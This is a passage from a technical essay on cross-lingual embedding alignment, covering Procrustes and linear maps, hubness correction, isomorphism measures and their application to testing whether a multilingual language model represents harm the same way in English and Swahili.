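The simplest map is the least-squares one, which minimises the total squared distance between the mapped vectors and their translations:

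$$\min_W \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F^2, \qquad W = YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}$$

The formula on the right holds when $XX^\top$ has an inverse, which requires at least as many pairs as dimensions. This map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

Procrustes alignment minimises the same quantity but requires $W$ to be orthogonal. Because an orthogonal map leaves lengths alone,

$$\lVert WX - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top)$$

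Only the last term depends on $W$. The trace in it is the sum of the dot products between mapped vectors and their translations, so the best map makes this sum as large as possible. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, and another orthogonal matrix. Applied to $YX^\top$, it gives

$$YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\, U^\top W V)$$

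The matrix $U^\top W V$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when $U^\top W V$ is the identity matrix, which gives the solution $W = UV^\top$.

To check a map, researchers apply it to held-out words and look for the nearest vector in the other language. In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors are close neighbours of a great many others. These "hubs" keep turning up as wrong translations. Conneau and colleagues correct for them with a score they call CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling):

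$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx, y) = 2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y)$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the candidate $y$ and its ten nearest mapped source words. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the mapped word and an $r_S$ of 0.55, while the right translation has a cosine of 0.55 and an $r_S$ of 0.35. Plain cosine ranks the hub first. CSLS scores the hub $0.65 - r_T$ and the right translation $0.75 - r_T$, so it ranks the translation first. In Conneau and colleagues' tests, CSLS raised English–Spanish accuracy from 77.4 to 81.4 percent with the same Procrustes map. CSLS corrects the search without changing the map, so it helps in judging how good a map is but has no role in comparing two harm directions.

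Researchers can fit a map with a tiny seed dictionary, or even none. In self-learning, they fit a map on a few pairs, use it to translate the vocabulary, keep the words that are each other's nearest neighbours as a new dictionary, and repeat. According to *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018), this can work from 25 pairs but gets stuck when the first map is too poor. The method in that paper builds its first dictionary without translations, by matching words whose similarities to the rest of their own vocabulary have the same distribution. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) describes a further safeguard, dropping some candidate pairs at random in the early rounds so that the loop explores more matches. Aldarmaki, Mohan and Diab (2017), in *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities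 in Monolingual Embeddings*, instead start from words with similar neighbourhoods and adjust the matches until distances between words agree across the languages. Conneau and colleagues trained a classifier to tell mapped vectors from real target vectors, trained the map to make the two harder to distinguish, and refined the result with Procrustes. This roughly matched the dictionary-based map for English–Spanish (81.7 against 81.4 percent) but did worse for English–Chinese (32.5 against 42.7). *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) points out that their approach assumes nearly isomorphic spaces. Methods like these also match the whole vocabulary, so researchers testing harm would have to remove the harm-related words first to keep the map neutral.

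### A ladder of maps for one model

In a single multilingual model, both languages use the same coordinates, so fitting a map is optional. It makes sense to try the simplest comparison first and allow more flexibility only if that fails.

| Map | Effect on an activation $h$ | Free numbers if $d$ = 4,096 | What success on held-out items suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | 0 | The languages share coordinates |
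| Mean shift | $h + s$ | 4,096 | The languages share directions but differ by a constant offset |
| Rotation | $Wh$, $W$ orthogonal | 8.4 million | Concepts stand in the same relations but occupy different dimensions |
| General linear | $Wh$, any $W$ | 16.8 million | One language's activations predict the other's, though distances may differ |

Sentiment directions seem similar enough across languages that no map is needed. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, each language's sentiment direction had an average cosine of at least 0.937 with a joint multilingual direction in all three models tested, with Javanese the lowest. This comparison is lenient, though, if the joint direction draws on the same languages. For example, five directions of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.85 would each have a cosine of 0.94 with their average.

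For a mean shift, $s$ is the difference between the two languages' average activations on parallel text. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) includes this shift as a baseline for bringing one language's activations closer to another's. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes the averages by taking the mean over all tokens in each language, then subtracting the mean across languages to remove the content the texts share. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), simple difference vectors controlled the language of a model's output better than more sophisticated statistical methods, which suggests that a constant offset captures much of the difference between two languages' activations.

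A mean shift doesn't change the cosine between two harm directions, because a constant offset cancels when one mean is subtracted from another. It can still restore an English probe's accuracy on Swahili if the threshold was the only thing wrong.

A rotation can reveal matches that a shift can't, but a successful rotation is weak evidence that the languages share machinery. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that shared no weights and each learned a single language from separate text. A single rotation, fitted on parallel sentences, aligned the models' activations. When the researchers inserted a rotated English activation into a German model as it completed a factual sentence, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. Two languages in one model could therefore match through a rotation because both describe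 the same world, even if they share no more machinery than two separate models do.

A good fit from a general linear map is the weakest evidence that two languages share a representation, because the map can stretch a direction along which English prompts barely differ to match one along which Swahili prompts differ a lot. More flexible maps also tend to do worse in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that these maps came closer to the target activations than a rotation did but were worse at finding the right translation. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which transfers steering vectors between models, Procrustes was the best method tested and came within 5.6 points of the target model's own vectors on the paper's measure of steering. Ordinary linear regression did worse and was less consistent.

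General linear maps have another complication, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set out for transfer between models. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from A to B. A probe is a rule for scoring activations. To use A's probe $w_A$ on an activation from B, one first maps the activation back to A:

$$w_A \cdot (M_{B\to A} h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A) \cdot h_B$$

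The probe should therefore be multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. For a rotation, this gives the same vector as the forward map, but for other maps the results can differ greatly. If the forward map multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, a steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), and the cosine between the results is about 0.2. A difference in means is a displacement, so it should be multiplied by the forward map.

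### The neutral-map test

To test whether harm is the same concept in English and Swahili, researchers can fit a map on neutral material and see what it does to the harm direction:

1. Collect translated prompts that have nothing to do with harm, such as requests about cooking, travel or furniture.
2. Read their activations at the same layer and token position as for the harm prompts, and fit the map from English to Swahili.
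3. Check the map on held-out neutral prompts. If it can't find their translations, it isn't good enough to test anything else.
4. Extract the harm direction separately in each language, apply the map to the English one, and take its cosine with the Swahili one.

A model with two dimensions shows what the map adds. Suppose that its Swahili activations are its English ones turned by 90 degrees. "Table" is at (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Swahili, and "river" is at (0, 1) in English and (−1, 0) in Swahili. With these two seed pairs $X$ is the identity matrix, so $YX^\top$ is just $Y$. Since $Y$ is already a rotation, Procrustes returns it unchanged:

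$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the harm direction is (0.8, 0.6) in English and (−0.6, 0.8) in Swahili. Their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the raw cosine is 0 and the directions look unrelated. But $W$ maps (0.8, 0.6) exactly to (−0.6, 0.8), so the cosine after mapping is 1. The same map therefore relates the two languages' harm directions and their representations of tables and rivers.

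The raw cosine can also be high when the cosine after mapping is low. If the harm direction is (0.8, 0.6) in both languages, the raw cosine is 1. The map still rotates the English vector to (−0.6, 0.8), so the cosine after mapping is 0. Rotating the Swahili vector back by 90 degrees gives (0.6, −0.8) in the English space. If that were the English direction for rudeness, the map would send it to the Swahili direction for harm.

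The raw match is still informative in that case. A model could detect harm in any language and write the result to one fixed direction, while keeping its ordinary vocabulary in different dimensions for each language. Because later layers apply the same weights to every language, a steering vector could then work equally well in English and Swahili even though the neutral map predicts a mismatch. The raw cosine and the mapped cosine measure different things, so researchers should report both.

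Sadeghi and Becker provide a close precedent, although they compared three English-prompted models instead of languages. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text without concept labels, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering with the transferred difference in means kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. A map fitted on neutral text can evidently transfer a concept it wasn't fitted on, but good probe results don't guarantee that steering will transfer equally well.

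Leaving out harmful prompts may not make the fitting set neutral enough, because the remaining prompts can still contain harm-related words. A map fitted on "poison", for example, already carries some information about "poisonous". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which fits rotations between separately trained models, uses fitting and test sets that share no word stems. It also fits a rotation on shuffled pairs as a control. The equivalent control in the harm test is a map fitted on mismatched English and Swahili prompts, which should fail to align the harm directions. Directions for other concepts are as useful a baseline here as for raw cosines.

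The opposite risk is that the material is too neutral. If prompts about furniture never vary along the dimensions the model uses for harm, they can't determine where the map should send those dimensions. Suppose the neutral activations cover only half of each harm direction's squared length. The map then handles the other half arbitrarily, so the cosine would be only about 0.5 even if the two languages shared the directions perfectly. Researchers should measure this coverage before interpreting a low cosine. Adding emotional or evaluative prompts that don't involve harm, such as complaints about bland food, might increase coverage.

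### From word embeddings to language models

Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, applied the old word-translation test to ten multilingual models. They took 4,397 noun concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. They fitted a Procrustes map from each of the other languages into English using up to 3,000 concepts, then used CSLS to search for the English matches of the remaining 1,397. Guessing would find fewer than 0.1 percent of them.

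They also read the concepts in two ways. The first simply used the word's own activations, at the last token in some models and averaged over tokens in others. The second placed the word in a prompt asking the model to summarise the concept in one word, and used the final activation. These are the percentages of concepts matched correctly in Llama-2-13B:

| Language | Last token: no map | Mapped | "Ceiling" | Prompted: no map | Mapped | "Ceiling" |
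|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.8 | 32.0 | 98.5 | 59.3 | 53.6 | 87.5 |
| Romanian | 21.1 | 14.6 | 96.1 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 82.4 |
| Basque | 13.7 | 5.7 | 97.0 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 75.3 |
| Finnish | 9.5 | 3.9 | 93.7 | 23.9 | 18.7 | 80.0 |
| Japanese | 24.2 | 6.4 | 98.1 | 15.6 | 23.5 | 88.1 |
| Thai | 0.9 | 0.4 | 90.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 46.4 |

The "ceiling" is the score when the map is also fitted on the test concepts. Without any map, Llama-2-13B already matched 59 percent of French concepts in the prompted reading, which means much of the alignment was present in the model's own coordinates. Fitting a map often made the matching worse.

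In other models, the map made a large difference. With prompted readings, BLOOMZ-7B1 went from 2.6 to 55.6 percent on French, and the 13-billion-parameter mT0 model went from 5.2 to 34.9 percent on Finnish. Anyone who compared only raw vectors in those models would have concluded that the languages had almost nothing in common. But it isn't clear that the languages occupy different dimensions. Part of the gain may come from correcting a constant offset, because a rotation can also carry one language's average onto the other's, and Peng and Søgaard didn't report results for a mean shift alone.

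Mapped scores were generally highest for French and Romanian, which are Indo-European like English, and lowest for Japanese and Thai, which are unrelated to English and use other scripts. Language family is only one possible reason. The amount of available text also differs, and the web corpus that Peng and Søgaard use as a guide to it has 77 billion tokens of French and 105 million of Basque. In addition, about 15 percent of the French words are spelled exactly like the English ones. The ranking also isn't stable, since in the prompted mT0 model Japanese (33.4 percent) and Thai (29.1 percent) scored far above Basque (5.7 percent), which uses the Latin script.

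Abstract concepts aligned better than physical ones. In the prompted Llama-2-13B, the mapped French score was 63.5 percent for abstract concepts and 50.1 percent for an equally large set of physical ones. Ambiguity doesn't explain the gap, since the abstract words had more senses on average (2.94 against 1.96). Peng and Søgaard attribute it to frequency, because the median abstract word appeared 12,787 times in English Wikipedia and the median physical word 5,122 times. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing words of equal frequency. Harm, honesty and consent are abstract, but if frequency explains the gap, being abstract won't improve their alignment in a language where the words for them are rare in the training text.

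### When a map can fit anything

The number of dimensions gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling scores in the table are strong evidence that every language has nearly the same shape as English inside the model. Peng and Søgaard call these scores an upper bound that leaks test data, but still read the highest ones as a sign of near-isomorphism.

A general linear map in three dimensions has nine free numbers, but two translation pairs give only six equations, so some map will fit both pairs exactly even if the translations are wrong. This happens whenever there are no more pairs than dimensions and the source vectors are linearly independent. Activations in Llama-2-13B have 5,120 dimensions and the ceiling uses 4,397 pairs, so an unrestricted map could score 100 percent on randomly shuffled translations.

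Procrustes is stricter, because a rotation can fit all the pairs exactly only if every dot product between two English vectors equals the dot product between their translations. But in thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so this condition nearly holds for any pairing. Random-matrix theory gives an average cosine of about 0.75 between each mapped vector and its assigned partner when the vectors are random and spread evenly in all directions, with as many pairs as dimensions. With fewer pairs, the average is higher. Cosines with the other candidates stay near zero, so the search would find almost every partner even though the vectors in each pair are unrelated.

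The ceiling of 90 to 98.5 percent for Llama-2-13B's last-token readings is therefore very likely inflated. On held-out concepts, the mapped scores were between 0.4 and 32 percent, below the unmapped scores in every language except French. In all six languages, the ceiling is higher for the last-token reading than for the prompted reading, even though the prompted reading scores higher on held-out concepts. Peng and Søgaard took the lower prompted ceiling as evidence that prompting makes the relation between languages less linear, but it may be lower only because the prompted activations occupy fewer dimensions, so the map can fit less noise.

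Width can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOMZ-7B1 and Llama-2-7B both have 4,096 numbers per activation, yet their last-token ceilings for French are 34.5 and 87.6 percent. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, to a degree that differs by model. Recomputing the ceiling with shuffled translations would show how much of it comes from the linear map's flexibility alone.

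Overfitting also explains how a map can do worse than no map. The 3,000 seed pairs leave at least 2,120 of Llama-2-13B's dimensions undetermined, and in a multilingual model, leaving those dimensions unchanged is often better than rotating them arbitrarily. French accuracy for the last-token reading rose from 15.4 percent with 1,000 seeds to 24.8 with 2,000, and was still rising at 32.0 with all 3,000. In the prompted Aya 101 model, it rose only from 46.0 to 47.7 percent, which suggests that more seeds would add little.

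The problem can begin well before the dimensions outnumber the pairs. Xing and colleagues fitted their maps on about 5,400 word pairs. When they increased both embeddings from 300 to 700 dimensions, accuracy with the unrestricted map fell from 30.4 to 20.7 percent. With normalised vectors and an orthogonal map, accuracy rose slightly, from 39.0 to 41.0 percent.

Grammar is an extreme case because there are only a handful of points to align. In *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed an average vector for each word class, such as noun or verb, and each grammatical relation, such as subject or object. They did this in 43 languages for the model mBERT and in 20 for LLaMA 7B. A good fit between so few averages is weak evidence by itself, so they also tried swapping the averages within one language or replacing them with randomly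 chosen examples. The real averages aligned significantly better. They also trained a classifier on 28 languages and fitted a small map for each new language. With 50 labelled sentences per language, accuracy on word classes averaged 62.5 percent over 30 low-resource languages, compared with 56.6 percent for a version that used no sentences from the new language. This result is better evidence than the fit because it tests the maps on new sentences.

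Overfitting can cause errors in either direction in the neutral-map test. If the fitting set contains harmful prompts, an overfitted map will align the harm directions whether or not the languages share the concept. With a clean set, it will map the English harm direction to an arbitrary one, making a shared concept look unshared. The simplest protection is to use several times as many neutral pairs as there are activation dimensions. When a language has too little parallel text for that, researchers can first reduce the activations to the few hundred dimensions in which neutral prompts vary most, provided that most of the harm direction survives the reduction. They can also penalise the map for departing from the identity, so that it changes the model's coordinates only where the data support a change.

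## When do the spaces of two languages have the same shape?

A rotation can map English activations onto Swahili ones only if the distances between concepts are nearly the same in both languages. Researchers call such spaces isomorphic, though they use the word more loosely than mathematicians do and treat isomorphism as a matter of degree. If two spaces differ in shape, no rotation fits well, and a mapped harm direction may land in the wrong place simply because the fit is poor. Most of the evidence on what makes shapes differ comes from a debate about word embeddings.

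### Evidence that the shapes differ

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested the assumption, made by dictionary-free methods, that the spaces of two languages have nearly the same shape. They linked each English word to its nearest neighbours and checked whether the Spanish translations formed the same pattern of links. The patterns matched in only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns.

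That test is very strict, because one changed link is enough to fail it. Conneau and colleagues' unsupervised method still works well for English and Spanish, so two spaces can fail the test but be similar enough to align.

The same method's failures on other pairs are more informative. From English, it translated 47 percent of words into Polish and 33 percent into Turkish, but fewer than 0.1 percent into Estonian, Finnish or Greek. The training text mattered as much as the language. With parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents cut to the same size, English and Spanish aligned well when their texts came from the same source, but accuracy fell almost to zero when the sources differed. Changing the training algorithm could also make the method fail. Skip-gram learns to predict the surrounding words from a word, and CBOW does the reverse. When Søgaard and colleagues switched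 only the Spanish side from skip-gram to CBOW, accuracy fell from 81.89 percent to zero, although the new Spanish vectors did about as well as the old ones on a test of word similarity.

The unsupervised search scored near zero even though a usable rotation existed, so those scores don't show that the shapes had nothing in common. In the same paper, fitting a Procrustes rotation with identically spelled words as a seed dictionary raised accuracy to 28 percent for Finnish, 31 percent for Estonian and 43 percent for Greek. Even without the dictionary, about one run in ten found a map for these languages as good as the Turkish one, and the runs differed only in their random seed. Better evidence of a difference in shape is that Finnish reached only 28 percent with the seed dictionary, while Spanish reached 83.

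Søgaard and colleagues argued that a lack of text could not explain the Finnish result, because alignment still scored zero when the Finnish vectors came from a web corpus of 1.7 billion words. But the English vectors apparently still came from Wikipedia, and using different sources for the two languages had been enough to make the alignment of English and Spanish fail.

### Three measures of shape

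Since an exact match is too much to ask, researchers use measures that give partial credit. Eigenvector similarity compares the two graphs of nearest neighbours. If $A$ records which words are linked and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of how many links each word has, the matrix $L = D - A$ is the graph's Laplacian. Its eigenvalues summarise how the graph hangs together. For example, the number of zeros among them is the number of separate clusters. The measure is

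$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\lambda_{1i} - \lambda_{2i})^2$$

where $\lambda_{1i}$ and $\lambda_{2i}$ are the $i$-th largest eigenvalues in the two languages. For each graph, one counts how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 90 percent of the total, and $k$ is the smaller count. Despite the name, lower values mean more similar graphs. Four words linked in a chain have eigenvalues 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0. If one word is instead linked to each of the other three, they are 4, 1, 1 and 0. Here $k$ is 2, so $\Delta = (3.41-4)^2 + (2-1)^2 \approx 1.34$.

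Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, proposed the Gromov–Hausdorff distance for this purpose. It measures the worst mismatch left after the best possible rotation or reflection:

$$\mathcal{H}(X,Y) = \max\Big\{\max_{x}\min_{y} d(x,y),\; \max_{y}\min_{x} d(x,y)\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{GH}(X,Y) = \min_{f,g}\, \mathcal{H}(f(X), g(Y))$$

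Here $d$ is ordinary distance, and $f$ and $g$ are maps that preserve distances. Each word has a distance to the nearest word of the other language, and the score is the largest of these distances. Computing the score exactly is infeasible for large vocabularies, so researchers use an approximation.

Relational similarity needs translation pairs. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, use it alongside the other two measures. With $x_i$ for the English vectors and $y_i$ for their translations, it is the correlation

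$$\mathrm{RSIM} = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(\cos(x_i,x_j),\; \cos(y_i,y_j)\big)$$

which is 1 for identical shapes.

Relational similarity can detect a misplaced concept that $\Delta$ and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance both miss. Put four English words on a circle, with "danger" at 0 degrees, "harm" at 20, "shame" at 90 and "guilt" at 120. Suppose their Swahili translations are at the same four angles, but with the words for harm and shame swapped. Linking each word to its nearest neighbour gives two separate pairs in both languages, so $\Delta$ is 0. The two sets of points coincide, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is also 0. Both values indicate a perfect match because neither measure depends on which word is at which point. Relational similarity does depend on this, and its value is −0.18.

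It loses this advantage if each list of cosines is sorted by size before the lists are correlated, because the sorted lists here are identical and the score would be 1. Vulić and colleagues say their version uses sorted lists, so it matters which version a study computes.

Relational similarity has a different weakness, which is that one word barely affects the score when the vocabulary is large. Among 1,000 words there are 499,500 pairs, and only 999 of them (0.2 percent) include "harm". If the cosines for "harm" were unrelated in the two languages and everything else matched perfectly, the score would still be about 0.998. A single isolated word can determine the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, but a word that moves into a crowded neighbourhood hardly changes it.

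The measures can also disagree about the same embeddings. For fully trained English and Spanish, Vulić and colleagues report these values:

| Measure | Frequent words | Rare words | Which words match better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational similarity | 0.652 | 0.559 | Frequent |
| Eigenvector similarity ($\Delta$) | 4.86 | 10.95 | Frequent |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | 0.274 | 0.205 | Rare |

Translation was better for frequent words, the opposite of what one would expect from the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. Scores also depend heavily on preprocessing. For frequent words in one late snapshot of the Spanish embeddings, $\Delta$ was 411 with raw vectors and 7 after centring them and scaling them to length 1.

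### Distant languages and separate training

Patra and colleagues found that the spaces of languages distantly related to English tended to differ more in shape from the English space. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance from English was 0.17 for French and 0.20 for Spanish, but 0.50 for Hindi and 0.92 for Korean. Translation was also less accurate between languages with larger distances. The correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.73 to 0.87 in magnitude, depending on the method, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for eigenvector similarity.

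Swedish doesn't fit this explanation. It is a Germanic language like English, yet its distance was 0.46, about the same as Greek and well above Ukrainian (0.34). The text may be the cause. The embeddings came from Wikipedia, and Vulić and colleagues note that a bot wrote most of the articles in the Swedish edition.

If training two languages separately causes the mismatch, training them together should reduce it. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training English with each of four other languages on translated web text. The joint method also trained each word's vector to predict the context of the word's translation. The comparison method trained the languages separately and then mapped them. For Finnish and English, joint training reduced $\Delta$ from 115.9 to 28.9 and raised translation accuracy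 from 26.3 to 65.2 percent. Joint training gave all four languages a similar $\Delta$, between 26.5 and 32.8, so Finnish was no longer an outlier.

This shows that the Finnish language itself does not prevent a good match with English. It is weaker evidence about the effect of separate training, because the joint method learned from word-by-word alignments while the mapping method had no dictionary. Finnish also had the least text, with 55 million English words in its parallel corpus compared with 503 million for German. A multilingual language model falls between joint and separate training, because its languages share weights but most of its training text has no translation.

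### How much of the mismatch comes from thin training

In 2020, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard revisited their own conclusion. Languages unlike English often have little text, so the earlier comparisons had mixed the effect of language difference with the effect of scarce text. To separate the two effects, they trained new embeddings on samples of different sizes from the Wikipedias of well-resourced languages, then mapped English onto them. A sample of 50,000 Spanish sentences, for instance, is about the size of the Amharic or Yoruba Wikipedia. Alignment and relational similarity both improved as the samples grew, for Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Longer training also helped, and relational similarity kept rising after translation accuracy had levelled off.

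The clearest control mapped one English space onto another. A space trained on a sample of the English Wikipedia matched the full English space perfectly only once the sample reached 1 million sentences for frequent words and 5 million for rare ones. Most low-resource Wikipedias are smaller than that. Differences between languages are therefore not the whole problem, since too little training data also makes spaces match imperfectly.

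Vulić and colleagues then compared Spanish with languages spoken in the same regions. They scored translation by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word a score of 1 if the right translation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. With full Wikipedias, English–Spanish scored 0.572 and English–Quechua 0.066. When they cut the Spanish text to the size of the Quechua text, Spanish fell to 0.037, below the 0.054 that Quechua scored on its own reduced sample.

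That is strong evidence that so little text would ruin the alignment of any language. It doesn't show that Quechua would align as well as Spanish with more text, because a real difference between the languages wouldn't be visible when both scores are near zero.

Basque has enough text for a more informative comparison:

| Training text | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
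| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Samples also matched for topic | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, with inflections removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap between the Spanish and Basque scores falls by more than half. Matching the amount and topic of the text accounts for only 0.048 of the drop, while removing inflections, so that "walks" and "walked" both become "walk", accounts for 0.114. Removing inflections narrows the gap because it lowers the Spanish score and hardly changes the Basque one. Inflection is also a real difference between languages, so the remaining gap of 0.129 understates how much such differences matter for this pair.

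Even so, languages can differ in inflection and still express the same concepts. Part of inflection's effect may come from sparse data, because when a verb has dozens of forms, each form appears less often. Languages do sometimes divide up meaning differently. Spanish "dedo", for example, means both "finger" and "toe". Vulić and colleagues consider such mismatches relatively rare, though they didn't measure how much of the remaining gap comes from them.

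Other pairs had smaller gaps. The gap between Spanish and Galician, a close relative, was 0.068 and vanished once the samples matched in size and topic. The gap between Bengali and Tamil, which belong to different families, fell from 0.101 to 0.031 under all the controls. The evidence suggests that training conditions explain much of the gap, and that the remainder varies by language.

### Bending the map or reshaping the spaces

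One way to align two spaces that differ in shape is to use a nonlinear map. Ormazabal and colleagues cite Nakashole and Flauger's argument that a linear map works within small regions but not across a whole space. *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) supports this argument by showing that a single linear map from English to either French or Chinese translated some regions much better than others.

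In *LNMAP*, Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty (2020) trained a network for each language that compresses its embeddings into a code and reconstructs them, then fitted a non-linear map between the codes. With 1,000 seed pairs, accuracy between English and ten languages they class as low-resource averaged 43.4 percent, compared with 38.2 for the best linear method given the same pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage shrank to about one point. For well-resourced languages, a version with linear compression did better.

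It isn't clear that making the map non-linear caused the improvement. For Bengali to English, replacing the non-linear map with an unrestricted linear one lowered accuracy only from 27.2 to 26.3 percent, while replacing it with a rotation lowered it to 14.8. Requiring the map to preserve distances may therefore have lowered accuracy more than requiring it to be linear. Mohiuddin and colleagues explain the small drop with the linear map differently, saying that the compression networks were still non-linear and could make up for the map's linearity.

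A non-linear map $f$ also complicates the test for harm, because it can change the same direction differently at different activations. Near an activation $h$, it maps a small step $v$ to $J_f(h)\,v$, where $J_f(h)$ is the matrix of $f$'s partial derivatives at $h$. The English harm direction could then correspond to one Swahili direction for a prompt about fraud and another for a prompt about poison. If $J_f(h)$ changes a lot between such prompts, comparing one average direction per language makes little sense.

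Another response is to reshape the spaces during training. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, trained embeddings for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil to do two things at once, predict words in context and match the shape of a fixed English space:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes the two languages' embedding spaces toward the same shape. When the two languages' text came from different kinds of sources and the researchers used no dictionary, ordinary embeddings produced no correct translations. Training the spaces to have similar shapes raised accuracy to between 7 and 14 percent.

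However, the measures of shape poorly predicted which embeddings would translate well. Across 25 training runs per language, relational similarity correlated negatively with translation accuracy in Ukrainian and Tamil (−0.54 in each) and was unrelated to it in Bengali. A measure that separates French from Korean can still be too coarse to rank different embeddings of the same language.

If developers train a model to make the shape of its Swahili space more like that of its English space, a match afterwards shows that the training worked. It is not evidence that Swahili text alone would have led the model to the same concept of harm.

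### Shape inside language models

Recent studies of language models find that both the training data and the languages themselves affect how similar the spaces are in shape. Zhou and colleagues compared their separately trained models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which makes a table of the similarities between every pair of sentences in each language, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. Across 36 language pairs, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. CKA rose steadily as they increased the training text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language, in line with the argument from shrunken Wikipedias.

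Swahili matched English well in this setting. English–Swahili CKA at the middle layer was 0.82, close to the English–Chinese value at the last layer and well above the 0.24 for shuffled pairs. The English and Swahili models were trained on equal amounts of text, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. Commercial models are trained on far less Swahili, so their Swahili space could match poorly even though the language itself is no obstacle.

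With equal data, though, languages with less similar grammar still had less similar spaces (a correlation of −0.64). Grammatical difference predicted CKA better than how well the models had learned their languages. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) likewise found that the similarities among 38 Indo-European languages inside 12 language models largely matched the languages' family tree.

The match looks far weaker for single words. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. The average rank correlation between two languages was above chance but very small, about 0.09 in mBERT and 0.07 in XLM-R.

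Part of the contrast with Zhou and colleagues comes from using a different measure, and part probably comes from reading words in isolation. Zhou and colleagues' own average CKA was only 0.36 for individual words in context, compared with 0.76 for whole sentences. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) shows the effect of context in a translation model. The distance between different concepts was 1.15 times the distance between translations of the same concept when the words stood alone, and 2.25 times when they appeared in a shared sentence. Removing each language's constant offset raised these ratios to 2.46 and 2.69. Tests for harm use whole prompts, so the sentence results are more relevant.

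Wang and colleagues also found that less closely related languages differed more in every group of concepts. This pattern is more convincing than the low overall correlation because they gave each language its own baseline, which should account for much of the effect of limited training. They found a better match for "socio-cultural" concepts than for nature and motion. But the socio-cultural group includes colours, numbers and tools, so we can infer little about moral concepts from this result.

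Local measures may be more reliable than global ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that a few high-variance dimensions can dominate CKA, and cite work in which only the agreement between neighbourhoods stayed above a properly calculated chance level. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses artificial languages that share their higher-level grammar rules but differ in the lower-level ones. It also favours local measures, because these do show the representations converging. One such measure is how highly a sentence's nearest neighbours in one space rank in the other.

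### What a shape score says about one concept

A high similarity score for the whole space is weak evidence that harm has the same position in both languages. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) examined emotion adjectives in models trained on Korean and English. Adjectives with no single-word equivalent in the other language had weaker matches than other emotion words in 94 percent of the embedding spaces tested from Korean to English, and in 97 percent from English to Korean. The 4,000 spaces in each direction all came from five models, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent tests would. Still, an average over the vocabulary would have hidden the mismatch, because the models represented most emotion words similarly in both languages.

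Researchers can test a single concept $c$ by restricting relational similarity to the pairs that include it:

$$s_c = \mathrm{corr}_{j \neq c}\big(\cos(x_c, x_j),\; \cos(y_c, y_j)\big)$$

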